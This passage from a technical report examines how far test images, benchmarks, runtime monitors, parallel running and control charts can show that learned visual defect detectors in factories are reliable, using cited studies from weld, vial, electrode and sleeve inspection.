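Test images can prove a modest claim about a learned inspection system under stated conditions, although some people argue that they can never prove such a system reliable. If the system catches all of 299 independent and representative defects, the test shows a miss rate below 1% at the agreed confidence. Showing a miss rate below one in a million takes about three million defective parts with no misses, and many factories will never produce that many. A larger sample doesn't help with a type of defect or lighting fault that is missing from the test.

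One option is to add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the network during operation. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, recommend this where nobody can formally demonstrate that the network meets its performance target. They note that many published networks have trouble exceeding 99% accuracy, but argue that one wrong prediction rarely causes an accident, because engineers design critical systems so that no single failure can cause one. They consider a network that keeps failing for some time the greater danger.

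That argument fits an aircraft with several independent safeguards better than it fits the weld station, where a single wrong OK verdict lets a defective weld through. The concern about persistent failure does apply there, as the broken flash shows.

Kaakai and Raffi built monitors for the brightness and blur of Renault's weld images. They altered images step by step, found where the network's performance fell sharply, and set the monitors' limits at those points. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, then tested the monitors on 11,000 images. LNE counted an alarm as correct if the disturbance was medium or strong.

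| Disturbance | Share of disturbed images detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 90% | 68% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 96% | 68% |
| Too dark | 99% | 79% |
| Too bright | 100% | 75% |

The unscreened fraction in the budget is 10% for vertical blur and about 1% for darkness, which is low enough for many targets. False alarms are a bigger problem. Between a fifth and a third of the alarms in the test were wrong, and the proportion would be higher on a production line where disturbed images are rarer. Kaakai and Raffi acknowledge that they need to reduce these alarms. The test also covered only disturbances that the monitors were built to detect. It measured whether the monitors detected them, but not how many wrong verdicts on welds this would prevent.

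Kaakai and Raffi also propose a monitor that reviews recent images and another that extrapolates trends, but they had no results for either. These monitors could catch a lamp that fades slowly while each image is still within its limits.

Making defects is another way to deal with the shortage of real ones. Posset and colleagues accept qualified substitutes and simulated products in a test kit if their size, shape, colour and movement match those of real defects. A manufactured physical defect goes through the same lighting, camera and handling as a real one, so it tests the whole station, whereas an image edited on a computer tests only the software. PIC/S advises against generated test data and requires a full justification for any use.

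Physical defects made on purpose are most useful for checking the smallest flaw the station can find, because their maker controls the size. They are much less useful for estimating the miss rate in production, where nobody controls the mix of defects. If one technician makes 299 scratches with the same needle and the station finds them all, that proves a low miss rate only for that technician's scratches.

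A plant can collect the missing evidence by releasing the system in stages while the old inspection is still in place. Gassenbauer describes a plan by Romain Veillon to test the model on digital images, then try the machine on a kit of real defects and compare it with manual inspection, and finally run production lots. Each stage costs more than the one before, so it makes sense to find the crude errors on the digital images.

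For the production stage, Posset and colleagues suggest that people re-inspect all or part of a batch, such as 5,000 units. How much this proves about the miss rate depends on how common defects are. If 2% of the units are defective, the 5,000 contain about 100 defects, and finding no escapes shows a miss rate below about 3%. If 0.1% are defective, there are about five, and finding no escapes proves very little about the miss rate. It still shows that fewer than about 0.06% of the units are escapes, provided that people would have found them, and that may be all the customer needs to know.

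The longer the station runs in parallel with human inspection, the stronger the evidence. A line that makes 1,000 welds an hour with 1.4% defective produces 299 defects in about 21 hours and 2,995 in about 214 hours. The operators still decide which welds pass during this period, so the station's mistakes do no harm. If one part in 10,000 is defective, collecting 2,995 defects at the same production rate would take almost three and a half years of continuous production. Such a factory has to rely more on deliberately made defects and accept a weaker claim about the miss rate.

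Parallel running can also miss defects, because it compares the station only with what the operators find. Suppose the station misses 1% of defects, and the operators overlook half of those because they are the faintest. The measured miss rate will be about 0.5%. To find the defects that both overlook, the factory needs another method, such as cutting open a random sample of the welds that both passed.

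## How benchmark results compare with production lines

A benchmark is a public collection of images with known answers that researchers use to compare detectors. On MVTec AD, the usual benchmark for industrial parts, the best detectors now make almost no ranking errors. They do much worse on newer benchmarks and on parts from real production, where the images are harder. Benchmark scores also leave out conditions factories face, such as how rare defects are.

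### MVTec AD and its ceiling

MVTec, a German machine vision company, released the MVTec AD dataset in 2019. It has 15 categories: five surfaces, such as leather and tile, and ten objects, such as bottles, screws and zips. Liang and Osorio Rivera count 3,629 defect-free training images and 1,725 test images. Of the test images, 1,258 show a defect, and each of these has a mask that marks the defective pixels. Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* that the dataset has only one viewpoint and one lighting arrangement.

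When Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained INP-Former, its average AUROC was 99.67%. It scored 100.0% in eight categories and lowest on screws, at 97.5%. Cao and colleagues report 99.6% for Dinomaly, another detector that rebuilds image features. This means INP-Former ranks a defective image above a normal one in about one more pair per thousand than Dinomaly does, a difference too small to help a factory choose between them.

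### A harder successor with hidden answers

MVTec AD 2 has 8,004 images in eight classes: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. According to *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the dataset is difficult because the liquid in the vials bends light, the sheet metal reflects like a mirror, the walnuts and wall plugs overlap at random, and some plastic fragments among the rice cover less than 0.1% of the image. Every class also appears under at least four kinds of lighting: normal, too dark, too bright and with additional lamps.

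MVTec publishes the answers for only one of the three test sets. Researchers can download the images in the other two but must send their results to an official server for scoring. The standard hidden set has the same lighting as the training images. The mixed set shows the same scenes under both familiar and unfamiliar lighting, so comparing results on the two sets shows the effect of lighting.

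Pixel-level F1 and AU-PRO both measure how well a detector outlines defects. F1 measures this at a single threshold. AU-PRO takes the share of each defect's pixels that the detector flags and averages it over all defects, so that small ones count as much as large ones. It then averages the result over a range of false alarm rates on good pixels, rather than relying on a single threshold. That range used to run from 0 to 30%, but the MVTec AD 2 paper stops at 5%, calling 30% too lenient for inspection.

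Roming and colleagues list these F1 scores on the hidden sets, apart from MSFlow's, which Zhang and colleagues give:

| Detector | Standard set | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

MSFlow, which estimates how probable each image feature is on a good part, is especially sensitive to lighting. Zhang and colleagues report that its AU-PRO fell by 51.1% from the standard set to the mixed one, and its F1 fell by a similar proportion.

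PatchCore has the lowest F1 in the table, but in figures quoted by Liang and Osorio Rivera, its AU-PRO was higher than that of EfficientAD, a fast student–teacher detector. PatchCore got 41.9% on the standard set and 35.8% on the mixed one, while EfficientAD got 40.0% and 25.3%. A badly placed threshold could explain PatchCore's low F1, because it would not affect AU-PRO. Published scores need careful comparison, since some reports omit details such as the test set, which Zhang and colleagues do not name when they give average AU-PROs of 53.8% for PatchCore and 58.7% for EfficientAD.

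### The VAND challenges

The Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection (VAND) workshop runs a competition on MVTec AD 2. In the 2025 edition, VAND 3.0, successful entries often used different settings for each class. SuperAD, for example, removed the background only for vials and wall plugs, and filled in closed outlines only for fabric and walnuts. VAND 4.0, in 2026, required entries to use the same design and settings for all classes. This is closer to factory conditions, where a new product arrives without labelled defects to tune on.

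SuperADD, Roming and colleagues' entry to VAND 4.0, is a detector of the PatchCore kind and needs no training. Besides varying the brightness of its training images, it works as follows:

1. It cuts each image into overlapping squares of 640 pixels. Seeing only part of the scene at once makes it less likely to flag an empty area merely because no training image was empty there.
2. The foundation model DINOv3 describes each cell of 16 by 16 pixels at four depths of the network. SuperADD has a memory bank for each depth and averages the four distances to the nearest entries.
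3. To shrink a bank, it counts how many of each entry's 100 nearest neighbours are closer than the average neighbour distance. It keeps the entries with the lowest counts, so rare but good surfaces stay in the bank.
4. It holds back an eighth of the good training images, takes the 95th percentile of their pixel scores and multiplies this by a fixed factor to get the threshold. Factors between 1.3 and 1.5 worked well.
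5. It joins the broken pieces of long, thin defects and fills closed outlines.

On the standard hidden set, F1 ranged from 88.5% for fabric to 11.6% for cans. For wall plugs, F1 was 79.2% on the public test set but 26.4% on the standard hidden set, where the defects are subtler, so the public score poorly predicted the hidden-set score for that product. SuperADD also tends not to detect when something is missing, such as when a wall plug has a piece broken off or a vial is empty, so a factory would need a separate check for these defects.

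Mixed lighting lowered SuperADD's score by only three points on average, so for most classes the remaining errors come mainly from the defects themselves. A detector can flag a defective part correctly but outline the defect badly, so a pixel score of 57% does not mean that it misses 43% of defective parts. SuperAD's F1 for whole images was 70.2% on the standard set and 74.4% on the mixed one, well above its pixel scores.

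### One lighting condition at a time

In their reproduction of INP-Former, Liang and Osorio Rivera scored each lighting condition in the public test set separately. Under normal lighting, AUROC averaged 68.2% and AU-PRO 32.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for the same classes. The numbered shifts are other lighting changes, which can differ from class to class.

| Lighting | Classes | AUROC | AU-PRO |
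|---|---|---|---|
| Too bright | 8 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Too dark | 8 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| Shift 1 | 8 | −1.7 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | 7 | −0.2 | −3.4 |
| Shift 3 | 7 | −2.5 | −5.9 |
| Shift 4 | 1 (vials) | +12.0 | −13.2 |

Each class has only 15 defective images and four to 12 good ones per condition. With four good images, there are 60 pairs of one defective and one good image, so ranking a single pair differently changes that class's AUROC by 1.7 points. The 12-point gain on vials may therefore be due to chance. The losses in AU-PRO are more consistent, and suggest that unfamiliar lighting makes defects harder to locate even when the ranking of images barely changes.

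The AUROC across all conditions together was 63.4%, lower than in any single condition. This would be expected if lighting shifts the scores of good and defective parts in the same direction, because a good part in poor light could then score higher than a defective one in normal light. An inspection station would do worse with lighting that varies from part to part than with lighting that changes once and stays the same.

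Settings did not carry over from MVTec AD to the newer MVTec AD 2 either. INP-Former normally summarises the good surface in six prototypes. On MVTec AD, using only one lowered the AUROC from 99.7% to 98.4%. On MVTec AD 2, using one instead of six raised the AU-PRO on the mixed hidden set from 28.5% to 34.0%.

### Twelve views and ten lightings

Cao and colleagues built M²AD to test the effects of viewpoint and lighting together. They photographed each of 999 specimens on a turntable from 12 angles, using a ring light and four bar lights to create ten lighting conditions at each angle. The 120 combinations of angle and lighting produced 119,880 images. The specimens include toy cars, dice, teapots and motors, and the researchers made the defects deliberately.

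In the test on single images, Dinomaly's AUROC was 81.3%, compared with 99.6% on MVTec AD. INP-Former's was 67.3%. The detectors had to accept so much normal variation that subtle defects no longer stood out. The training images covered all 120 combinations of conditions, so unfamiliar conditions did not cause the low scores. Low resolution probably contributed, because some defects shrink to about four pixels when the software reduces an image to 256 by 256.

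Even these scores leave out the hardest cases. A defect can disappear completely under the wrong light, so Cao and colleagues used a separately trained network to keep only images in which the defect was reliably detectable. This removed about a quarter of the defective images. A station with one camera and one lamp would not filter its images this way.

Averaging the scores of all 120 images raised Dinomaly's AUROC to 90.0% per specimen, and larger input images raised it to 93.0%. But adding views and lightings did not always help. One detector lost 0.9 points when the number of combinations rose from 48 to 72, perhaps because averaging dilutes the scores of the few images that show the defect.

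### Reflective parts at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States makes specialised components in small numbers. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026), Szklarzewski, George and colleagues tested 19 detectors on the laboratory's "BowTie" parts. The parts have reflective metal surfaces, and their defects are tiny gouges, nicks and embedded particles. The dataset had 1,224 images, 94 of them showing defects, from nine trays with three colour profiles. The researchers trained the detectors only on images of good parts, chose each threshold on a validation set that included defects, and applied it unchanged to the test set.

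The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 for good images and the F1 for defective ones, for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | All profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 0.872 | 0.760 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| Dinomaly | 0.861 | 0.712 | 0.744 | 0.771 |
| PatchCore | 0.817 | 0.500 | 0.820 | 0.720 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.811 | 0.578 | 0.797 | 0.715 |
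| CFlow | 0.863 | 0.170 | 0.721 | 0.708 |

No detector was best on every profile. CFlow, which like MSFlow estimates how probable the features are, was second best on profile 1 and worst on profile 2. The test set for profile 2 had 39 good images and 10 defective ones. CFlow scored 0.170 on it, the score a detector would get by rejecting all 49 images, so it apparently rejected them all. A detector that passed all 49 would score 0.443, not far below PatchCore's score.

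Converting the images to greyscale lowered CFlow's score by 0.440 on profile 1 and raised it by 0.558 on profile 2. Samples this small exaggerate such swings and make it hard for a factory to know which detector to trust.

Inspectors at the laboratory still make the final decision on each part, rather than any of these detectors. The laboratory began using a tool that highlights suspicious areas and proposes an outline for each, which the inspector accepts, rejects or adjusts. Previously, inspectors looked at each image in a separate viewer and typed their findings into a spreadsheet. The new tool saves the location of every defect, so the laboratory can use finished inspections to retrain its models. Inspectors were still trying it out, and Szklarzewski and colleagues had not yet measured whether it saved time or made decisions more consistent.

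### Metal sleeves in Vaasa

*Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line* (Ashraf, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Vaasa in Finland, compares a benchmark and a real part using the same software. The parts were polished steel sleeves about five centimetres long, photographed by a cheap webcam under a ring light. The training set had 340 good images, and the test set had 10 good images and 53 with scratches, dents, discolouration or flaws near the bevelled edges.

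The detector was SimpleNet, which adds random noise to the features of good patches and learns to tell the noisy features from the originals. On MVTec AD, its AUROC was 1.000 for leather and zips and 0.999 for metal nuts. On the sleeves, it was 0.53, barely better than chance. Varying the training images and stabilising the training raised this to 0.80. Another detector, INP-Former, scored 0.76 on the sleeves.

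Ashraf's test on the benchmark rules out a simple programming error, but the sleeve scores are imprecise. AUROC is the share of pairs of one good and one defective image that are ranked correctly. Each of the ten good test images appears in a tenth of these pairs, so one unusual good sleeve could change the AUROC by up to 0.10. The thesis also has no separate validation set, so the improved figure of 0.80 may be optimistic.

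### Battery electrodes

*LIBAD* (Sui, Lichau and colleagues, 2026) contains 744 patches of coated battery electrode from real roll-to-roll production lines. Each measures 50 by 40 millimetres, and 383 of them have one of 11 kinds of defect. The benchmark combines ordinary photographs of both sides with a coarse X-ray image from a system fast enough for the line. Some defects appear in only one of the two types of image.

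The main measure is the share of good patches that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of defective ones. With photographs alone, PatchCore flagged 67.6% of good patches, and adding the X-rays reduced this to 60.4%. The best method, Sui and colleagues' own DA-Core, flagged 54.3%, which they call too high for direct deployment. Its AUROC of 86.7% might have looked promising by itself.

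DA-Core changes how PatchCore shrinks its memory bank by giving extra weight to patches with many close neighbours. The usual selection favours unusual patches, so on a very uniform material PatchCore keeps too few examples of the common surface and flags ordinary variation. SuperADD does nearly the opposite of DA-Core, keeping the most isolated entries. Both papers report good results on their own images, so a factory would have to try both methods on its own product.

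### Rare defects

Defective parts make up 73% of the test images in MVTec AD and 78% of the test patches in LIBAD. They are usually far rarer in production, which lowers precision, as it would at the Bosch needle station. If a share *d* of parts is defective, and a detector catches a share *r* of those and falsely rejects a share *f* of good parts, then

precision = d × r / [d × r + (1 − d) × f].

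The table applies this to 100,000 parts and a detector that catches 95% of defects with 5% false alarms.

| Share of parts that are defective | Defective parts rejected | Good parts rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 69,350 | 1,350 | 98.1% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95.0% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16.1% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The detector has the same detection and false alarm rates in every row. On a balanced test set, 19 of every 20 rejected parts are defective. On a line where one part in a thousand is defective, an operator checking the rejected parts would see about 53 good ones for every defective one. For half of the rejected parts on that line to be defective, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

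AUROC does not change with the defect rate, so it does not reveal this problem. Average precision, another common measure, depends on the rate and can make a detector look better than it is. DA-Core had an average precision of 95.7%, but a random ranking of the LIBAD test patches would get about 78%. On a line where 1% of patches are defective, DA-Core's false alarm rate of 54.3% would mean that only 1.7% of the patches it rejected were defective.

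Rare defects also make it harder to choose a detector. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, tested 14 detectors on artificial data with two or ten measurements per part. Healthy parts formed three clusters, and faulty ones lay scattered around them. The training sets had 1,000 to 10,000 parts, with 0.05% to 20% of them faulty. Because the researchers generated the data, they could also calculate the best possible result.

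The number of faulty examples mattered most. With fewer than about 20, the best detectors learned only from healthy parts, for example by measuring a part's distance to the nearest healthy ones. Methods that also learned from faults performed as well once they had around 30 to 50 faulty examples. Additional healthy parts made little difference in most cases.

Wheat and colleagues also chose the detector with the best validation score, as a factory would, and then tested it on new data. With two measurements and only five faulty examples among 1,000 parts, its AUROC on the new data could be anywhere from 47.6 points lower than in validation to 1.6 points higher. With 50 faulty examples among 10,000 parts, the range narrowed to between 3.7 points lower and 1.3 points higher. The drops could be larger than the gains because the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be a lucky one.

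With ten measurements per part, even the best possible detector had an AUROC of 99% but missed 15% of faults when false alarms were limited to 1%. The exact figures will not carry over to a camera station, because the test used numerical measurements rather than images and half of the test parts were faulty. But a detector at a camera station can also have a high AUROC and still miss many faults.

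### Choices made with the test answers

A researcher who tries several thresholds or settings on the test images and reports the best result makes a detector look better than it would be in use. Sui and colleagues tried eight non-zero values for DA-Core's weight for common patches, which gave false alarm rates from 54.3% to 58.2%, and reported the lowest rate as their main result. The validation images had no defects, so the defects used to calculate those rates must have come from the test sets. The effect is small here, and all eight values did better than ordinary PatchCore.

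LIBAD's main measure also uses a threshold set from the test labels, because finding the point at which a detector catches exactly 95% of defects requires knowing which patches are defective. A factory has to fix its threshold in advance, so its actual detection rate could be higher or lower than 95%. Zhang and colleagues tuned SuperAD's threshold on the public labels, but their results on the hidden sets are still a fair test of that threshold.

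Training images can also end up in the test set. Ashraf found that an early version of the sleeve test set contained some of them, which raised the AUROC substantially. Suppose a test set with ten good images gives an AUROC of 0.53, and someone adds ten training images that the detector has memorised and scores below every defect. The AUROC rises to 0.765, the average of 0.53 and 1, although the detector has not improved.

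### Clean images and doubtful labels

Benchmark images are often cleaner than those a factory can get. The webcam in Vaasa darkened the image corners, and the ring light's reflection moved whenever a sleeve lay slightly differently. The sleeve defects covered about 0.08% of the image on average, while those in MVTec AD often cover several per cent. SimpleNet still located the sleeve defects fairly well, with a pixel AUROC of 0.91 even when its image AUROC was 0.53. A bright reflection on a good sleeve could score as high as a real scratch.

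Ashraf found that some training images of good parts also showed dark specks, machining marks and faint scratches within tolerance. A detector that learns to accept these marks is less likely to react to a small defect. This may be why INP-Former outlined the defects much better than SimpleNet but was slightly worse at deciding which sleeves were defective.

At Los Alamos, Szklarzewski and colleagues ran their detectors on the supposedly good training images and marked any image that at least six detectors flagged. After they retrained the detectors without the marked images, Dinomaly's score on profile 1 rose from 0.861 to 0.956, and PatchCore's on profile 2 rose from 0.500 to 0.764. But CFlow's score on profile 3 fell from 0.721 to 0.309, possibly because some of the marked images showed rare but acceptable surfaces. The researchers recommend that experts review such images instead of deleting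 them all.

Wrong labels in a test set also limit how accurately it can measure a detector's errors. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector appears to make errors on 2% of parts. To reduce this risk, Sui and colleagues had process engineers label the electrodes, battery researchers review the labels, and experts check them again with detailed X-rays. Few factories could do this for every product. Labellers would still disagree about some parts, because some flaws, such as discolouration on a steel sleeve, have no sharp boundary between acceptable and defective.

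### Speed

A detector can score well and still be too slow for the line. Liang and Osorio Rivera measured 40 milliseconds per image for INP-Former at its normal resolution on an Nvidia L4 processor. The vial line described earlier allows 500 milliseconds for 60 image patches, and INP-Former would take 2.4 seconds to process them one at a time. Processing several together would help, but the factory would probably still need faster hardware or a smaller network.

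Halving the width and height of the input cut the time to 11.7 milliseconds and lowered AU-PRO on MVTec AD by 2.9 points. Keeping the resolution and using a smaller network took 13.8 milliseconds and lowered AU-PRO by only 0.6 points, which is the better trade-off where defects are small. Cao and colleagues estimate that doubling the resolution takes about four times as much memory in a convolutional network and 16 times as much in a vision transformer, the kind of network INP-Former and Dinomaly use.

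For a continuous material, the time per image limits the speed of the line. DA-Core takes 13.1 milliseconds per electrode patch on a much more powerful processor, not counting image loading. If an electrode is 600 millimetres wide, 12 patches fit across it. Each row of patches then takes 157 milliseconds and covers 40 millimetres of length, so one processor could keep up with about 15 metres a minute. A faster line would need more processors or would leave some material uninspected.

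### Where benchmark-style methods work

Detectors of this kind can work well at a station that controls what the camera sees. The robot cell for transparent plastic rings, for example, caught every defective ring and passed 91% of the good ones. Kaulen and colleagues attached a ring light to the camera, and the robot always gripped the rings at the same points. The metal gripper caused strong reflections, but it always appeared in the same place, so the researchers could cut that strip out of every image.

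More training data and a finer anomaly map also raised the share of good rings that the cell passed. With a map of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it passed 72% of good rings after training on 47 rings and 91% after training on 94. With a map of 256 by 256 pixels, it passed only 76% after training on 94.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because Kaulen and colleagues set each threshold to catch every artificial defect in the test. The 91% is based on only 23 good rings, so the true false reject rate could be as high as 25% at 95% confidence. The results also don't show that the cell could work at a low defect rate. If one ring in a thousand were defective, only about 1% of the rejected rings would be defective.

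The Bosch needle station was trained on labelled defects, so its results are not evidence for detectors trained only on good parts. But like the ring cell, it inspects one type of part, holds it in a known position under controlled light, photographs it from many angles and makes one decision for the whole part. M²AD suggests that many angles alone are not enough, because they add normal variation as well as information. The ring cell keeps the variation from different views separate by using one detector per view.

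The sleeves in Vaasa were also under a ring light at a fixed distance from the camera, but their position varied, which moved the reflections on the polished steel. A fixture that held every sleeve in the same pose might therefore help more than a newer detector, although the two studies do not show how much of the difference comes from the material, the camera or the size of the defects. Kaulen and colleagues kept the light and the grip points fixed throughout, so their result does not show how the ring cell would perform after a lamp aged or the factory changed the plastic.

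## Keeping an accepted system valid as production changes

An acceptance test measures a station's performance with the lighting, fixture and parts in use that day. The result can go out of date quickly, as Mascha (2026) found at an Osram plant in Germany, described in *Operating visual machine learning systems in a manufacturing environment*. A camera there photographs a weld through a pinhole in the socket of a car headlight lamp. Mascha trained a network on 5,000 pictures from three days of production, and it reached almost 100% accuracy in validation. When it ran on the line alongside the old software, it soon began to miss critical defects.

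Several things had gone wrong. The three days had included welds with one stray bead of metal, but welds with two appeared only after a month. The part had shifted in the picture, the light was unstable, and the network tended to pass images that were too blurred or overexposed to judge. The engineers also changed their minds about which welds were acceptable, which made some training labels wrong.

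### What changes after acceptance

The table lists common changes and their usual effects at a station with an anomaly detector.

| Change | Images | Anomaly scores | Reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp ages | Slightly darker each week | Rise slowly on every part | Hardly moves at first, then climbs |
| Lens gets dirty | Hazy, or marked in one spot | Rise on every part | Climbs, or falls if the haze hides defects |
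| Fixture wears | Part shifts or turns | Rise and vary more between parts | Climbs |
| Production tool wears | Burrs, scratches or a rougher surface | Rise slowly where the tool touches the part | Climbs, rightly if parts are out of tolerance |
| New material batch | Different colour or gloss | Jump when the batch starts | Jumps, then may fall back with the next batch |
| New product variant | Different shape or print | Jump on every part of that variant | Can approach 100% for that variant |
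| New type of defect | Unfamiliar fault on a few parts | Rise on those parts, if at all | Often no visible change |

A classifier's reject rate can also fall when conditions change. If darker welds look more like its examples of good welds, it passes more of them, and nobody on the line complains. The reject rate therefore needs a lower alarm limit as well as an upper one.

Even with both limits, a reject-rate alarm can miss large changes. Suppose a station normally rejects 20 parts in every 1,000, and half of these are really defective. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 4.4, so limits set three standard deviations from the average are roughly 7 and 33. The alarm would not go off if false rejects doubled, which would raise the count to 30, or if the station began to miss half the defects, which would lower it to 15.

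### Test parts and self-checks

European rules for sterile medicines require factories to test an automated inspection machine with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* explains that factories usually run the test before and after each batch. The test is meant to reveal a loose cable, a dead lamp, an unstable trigger or the wrong product settings. Modern machines also check their own cameras and lighting intensity continuously. The guidance advises against routine tests in the middle of a batch, partly because someone might mix up test vials with the product. It does recommend testing after maintenance, a restart, an alarm or suspected drift.

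According to the guidance, it is reasonable to conclude that the machine worked throughout the batch if it passes both tests. The tests would reveal a lasting fault, such as a dead camera, but only the continuous checks would detect a flash that fails briefly and recovers.

Routine test parts are also usually easy to judge. According to Posset's *New Q&A concerning Visual Inspection*, the test set at the drug maker Roche includes 1,000-micrometre particles and vials with missing stoppers, which a working machine always detects. A machine that had gradually lost the ability to detect 50-micrometre particles would still pass. To detect such a loss, a factory needs some test parts close to the limit of what the station can detect, and has to track their scores from week to week as well as their verdicts. The parts can also change, so Posset recommends checking at least once a year that a test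 set is still representative.

Human re-inspection provides evidence from real production. For each batch, a person examines a random sample of the vials that the machine passed. For some products, this totals 30,000 vials a year, and Posset accepts the re-inspection in place of a separate yearly comparison on 5,000 vials. Finding no defects in 30,000 vials would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one passed vial in 10,000 is defective. But this is an average over the year. If one in 1,000 of the passed vials in a single batch were defective, a sample of 1,250 from that batch would contain no defective vial about 29% of the time.

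### A control chart for anomaly scores

Factories have long used control charts to monitor quantities such as weight and electrical current. Mascha applies the same method to a score that measures how far an image is from the training images. The calculation has four steps:

1. Score images from the accepted conditions and calculate their average, μ.
2. Divide these images into groups of equal size, average each group, and calculate the standard deviation of the group averages, σ.
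3. Set the chart's upper limit at μ + kσ, where *k* is usually between 3 and 6.
4. In production, average the scores of each new group and investigate if the result is above the limit.

Mascha sets a separate limit for single images at a high quantile of the individual scores. The chart can detect a much smaller shift because averaging largely cancels out random differences between parts.

Suppose the scores of good parts are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A single-image limit of 16.2 would reject about one good part in 1,000. The station also charts the average score of 100 good parts each day. If the parts are independent, that average has a standard deviation of 2/√100 = 0.2, so a chart limit at three standard deviations is 10.6. A lamp then begins to fade, adding 0.1 to every score each day.

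| Day | Average score | Chance that the day's average exceeds the chart limit | Good parts over the single-image limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 10.6 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 11.0 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 29 | 12.9 | Almost 100% | 5% |

By day 10 the chart has almost certainly raised an alarm, while the system still rejects only 0.5% of good parts. The factory has nearly three weeks to replace the lamp before false rejects reach 5%.

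However, parts from the same day are rarely independent. If differences between days raised the standard deviation of the daily averages to 0.5, the chart limit would have to be 11.5, and the average would not reach it until day 15. So σ should come from group averages observed over a long period, not from the formula 2/√100. A rare new defect, such as the weld with two beads, barely moves an average, so the chart can't replace the single-image limit or human sampling.

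Mascha tested the chart on about 7,350 weld images. A program shifted, rotated and brightened or darkened the images by random amounts that accumulated from one group of 50 to the next. A "repair" reset the images to normal. The table compares repairs on a fixed schedule with repairs triggered by the chart.

| Policy | Repairs | Good welds passed | Defective welds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 0 | 76.4% | 53.7% |
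| Fixed schedule | 4 | 94.5% | 75.3% |
| Chart of image scores | 4 | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| Fixed schedule | 14 | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Chart of classifier confidence | 14 | 99.7% | 92.6% |
| No drift | 0 | 99.9% | 94.4% |

Four well-timed repairs did more good than 14 at fixed intervals. A chart of the classifier's confidence worked as well as the chart of image scores but triggered more than three times as many repairs. Every simulated repair restored perfect conditions, which real repairs do not always do.

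The score was also only moderately good at showing which changes mattered. In a separate test with 200 random disturbances, Mascha checked whether the score was higher for those that reduced the classifier's accuracy than for harmless ones, and found an AUROC of 0.67. An alarm is therefore a reason to look at the station, but it doesn't prove that the station's verdicts have become worse.

Osram put the chart into use at the plant. Mascha reports that it had triggered no unnecessary interventions. Mascha also reports that, after a year of relabelling and retraining, a system the staff had considered a failure became reliable enough for Osram to plan the same approach on similar lines. Mascha does not report how many real faults the chart missed.

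After an alarm, Mascha recommends adjusting or repairing the equipment before changing the model. Retraining is expensive because experts have to label new images, and it often triggers an audit or a production stop. It also makes little sense to train a network to handle a dirty lens that somebody could clean. Mascha tested software that automatically searched for the camera settings that gave the lowest score. Even with 20 images per attempt, this restored at least 95% of the original accuracy in only 37% of trials on the weld images.

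### Selecting production images for retraining

Some changes, such as a permanent change of supplier, can't be fixed by a repair. The model then needs recent images with correct labels, and labelling them by hand takes time. In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid hand labelling by using the model's own predictions as labels and filtering out those most likely to be wrong. They tested this on printed wooden ice-lolly sticks and glass bottles.

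The first filter drops images on which the classifier has low confidence. Abbassi and colleagues corrected the confidence values with temperature scaling, then chose the lowest threshold at which the classifier reached an F1 score of 95% on the remaining validation images. This threshold was 0.79 for the sticks and 0.58 for the bottles.

The second filter rejects images that differ too much from the original training data. It describes each image by 64 numbers from an autoencoder and a colour histogram. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the original images at random values of these numbers. An unusual image ends up alone after few splits, and the filter rejects it. Abbassi and colleagues had no examples of real drift when they built the filter, so they tuned it to accept slightly blurred, brightened or sharpened images and reject severely altered ones.

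They then applied both filters to 356 stick images and 455 bottle images from periods when the classifiers were performing badly.

| Images kept | Sticks, correct label | Sticks, wrong label | Bottles, correct label | Bottles, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the confidence filter | 65.7% | 16.6% | 65.5% | 30.5% |
| After both filters | 50.3% | 8.9% | 31.4% | 5.5% |

All these percentages are shares of the whole production set. Filtering by confidence alone removed very few of the wrong labels on bottles, because the classifier was confident about most of its mistakes. With both filters, under 9% of the production images were kept with a wrong label. However, about 15% of the labels the model would learn from were wrong, for both sticks and bottles. Without any filter, 24% of the stick labels and 33% of the bottle labels would have been wrong.

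Abbassi and colleagues retrained each classifier once on the filtered images and once on all the images. The table gives F1 scores on the original validation images and on the production images.

| Classifier | Sticks, original | Sticks, production | Bottles, original | Bottles, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.2% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Retrained on all images | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
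| Retrained on filtered images | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

The gain of up to 14 percentage points was for the sticks, where performance remained poor. It came with a loss of five points on the original images, although the paper's summary describes the original results as uncompromised. For the bottles, the main benefit was avoiding the damage from unfiltered labels. The production scores may also be too high, because the production set included the images used for retraining.

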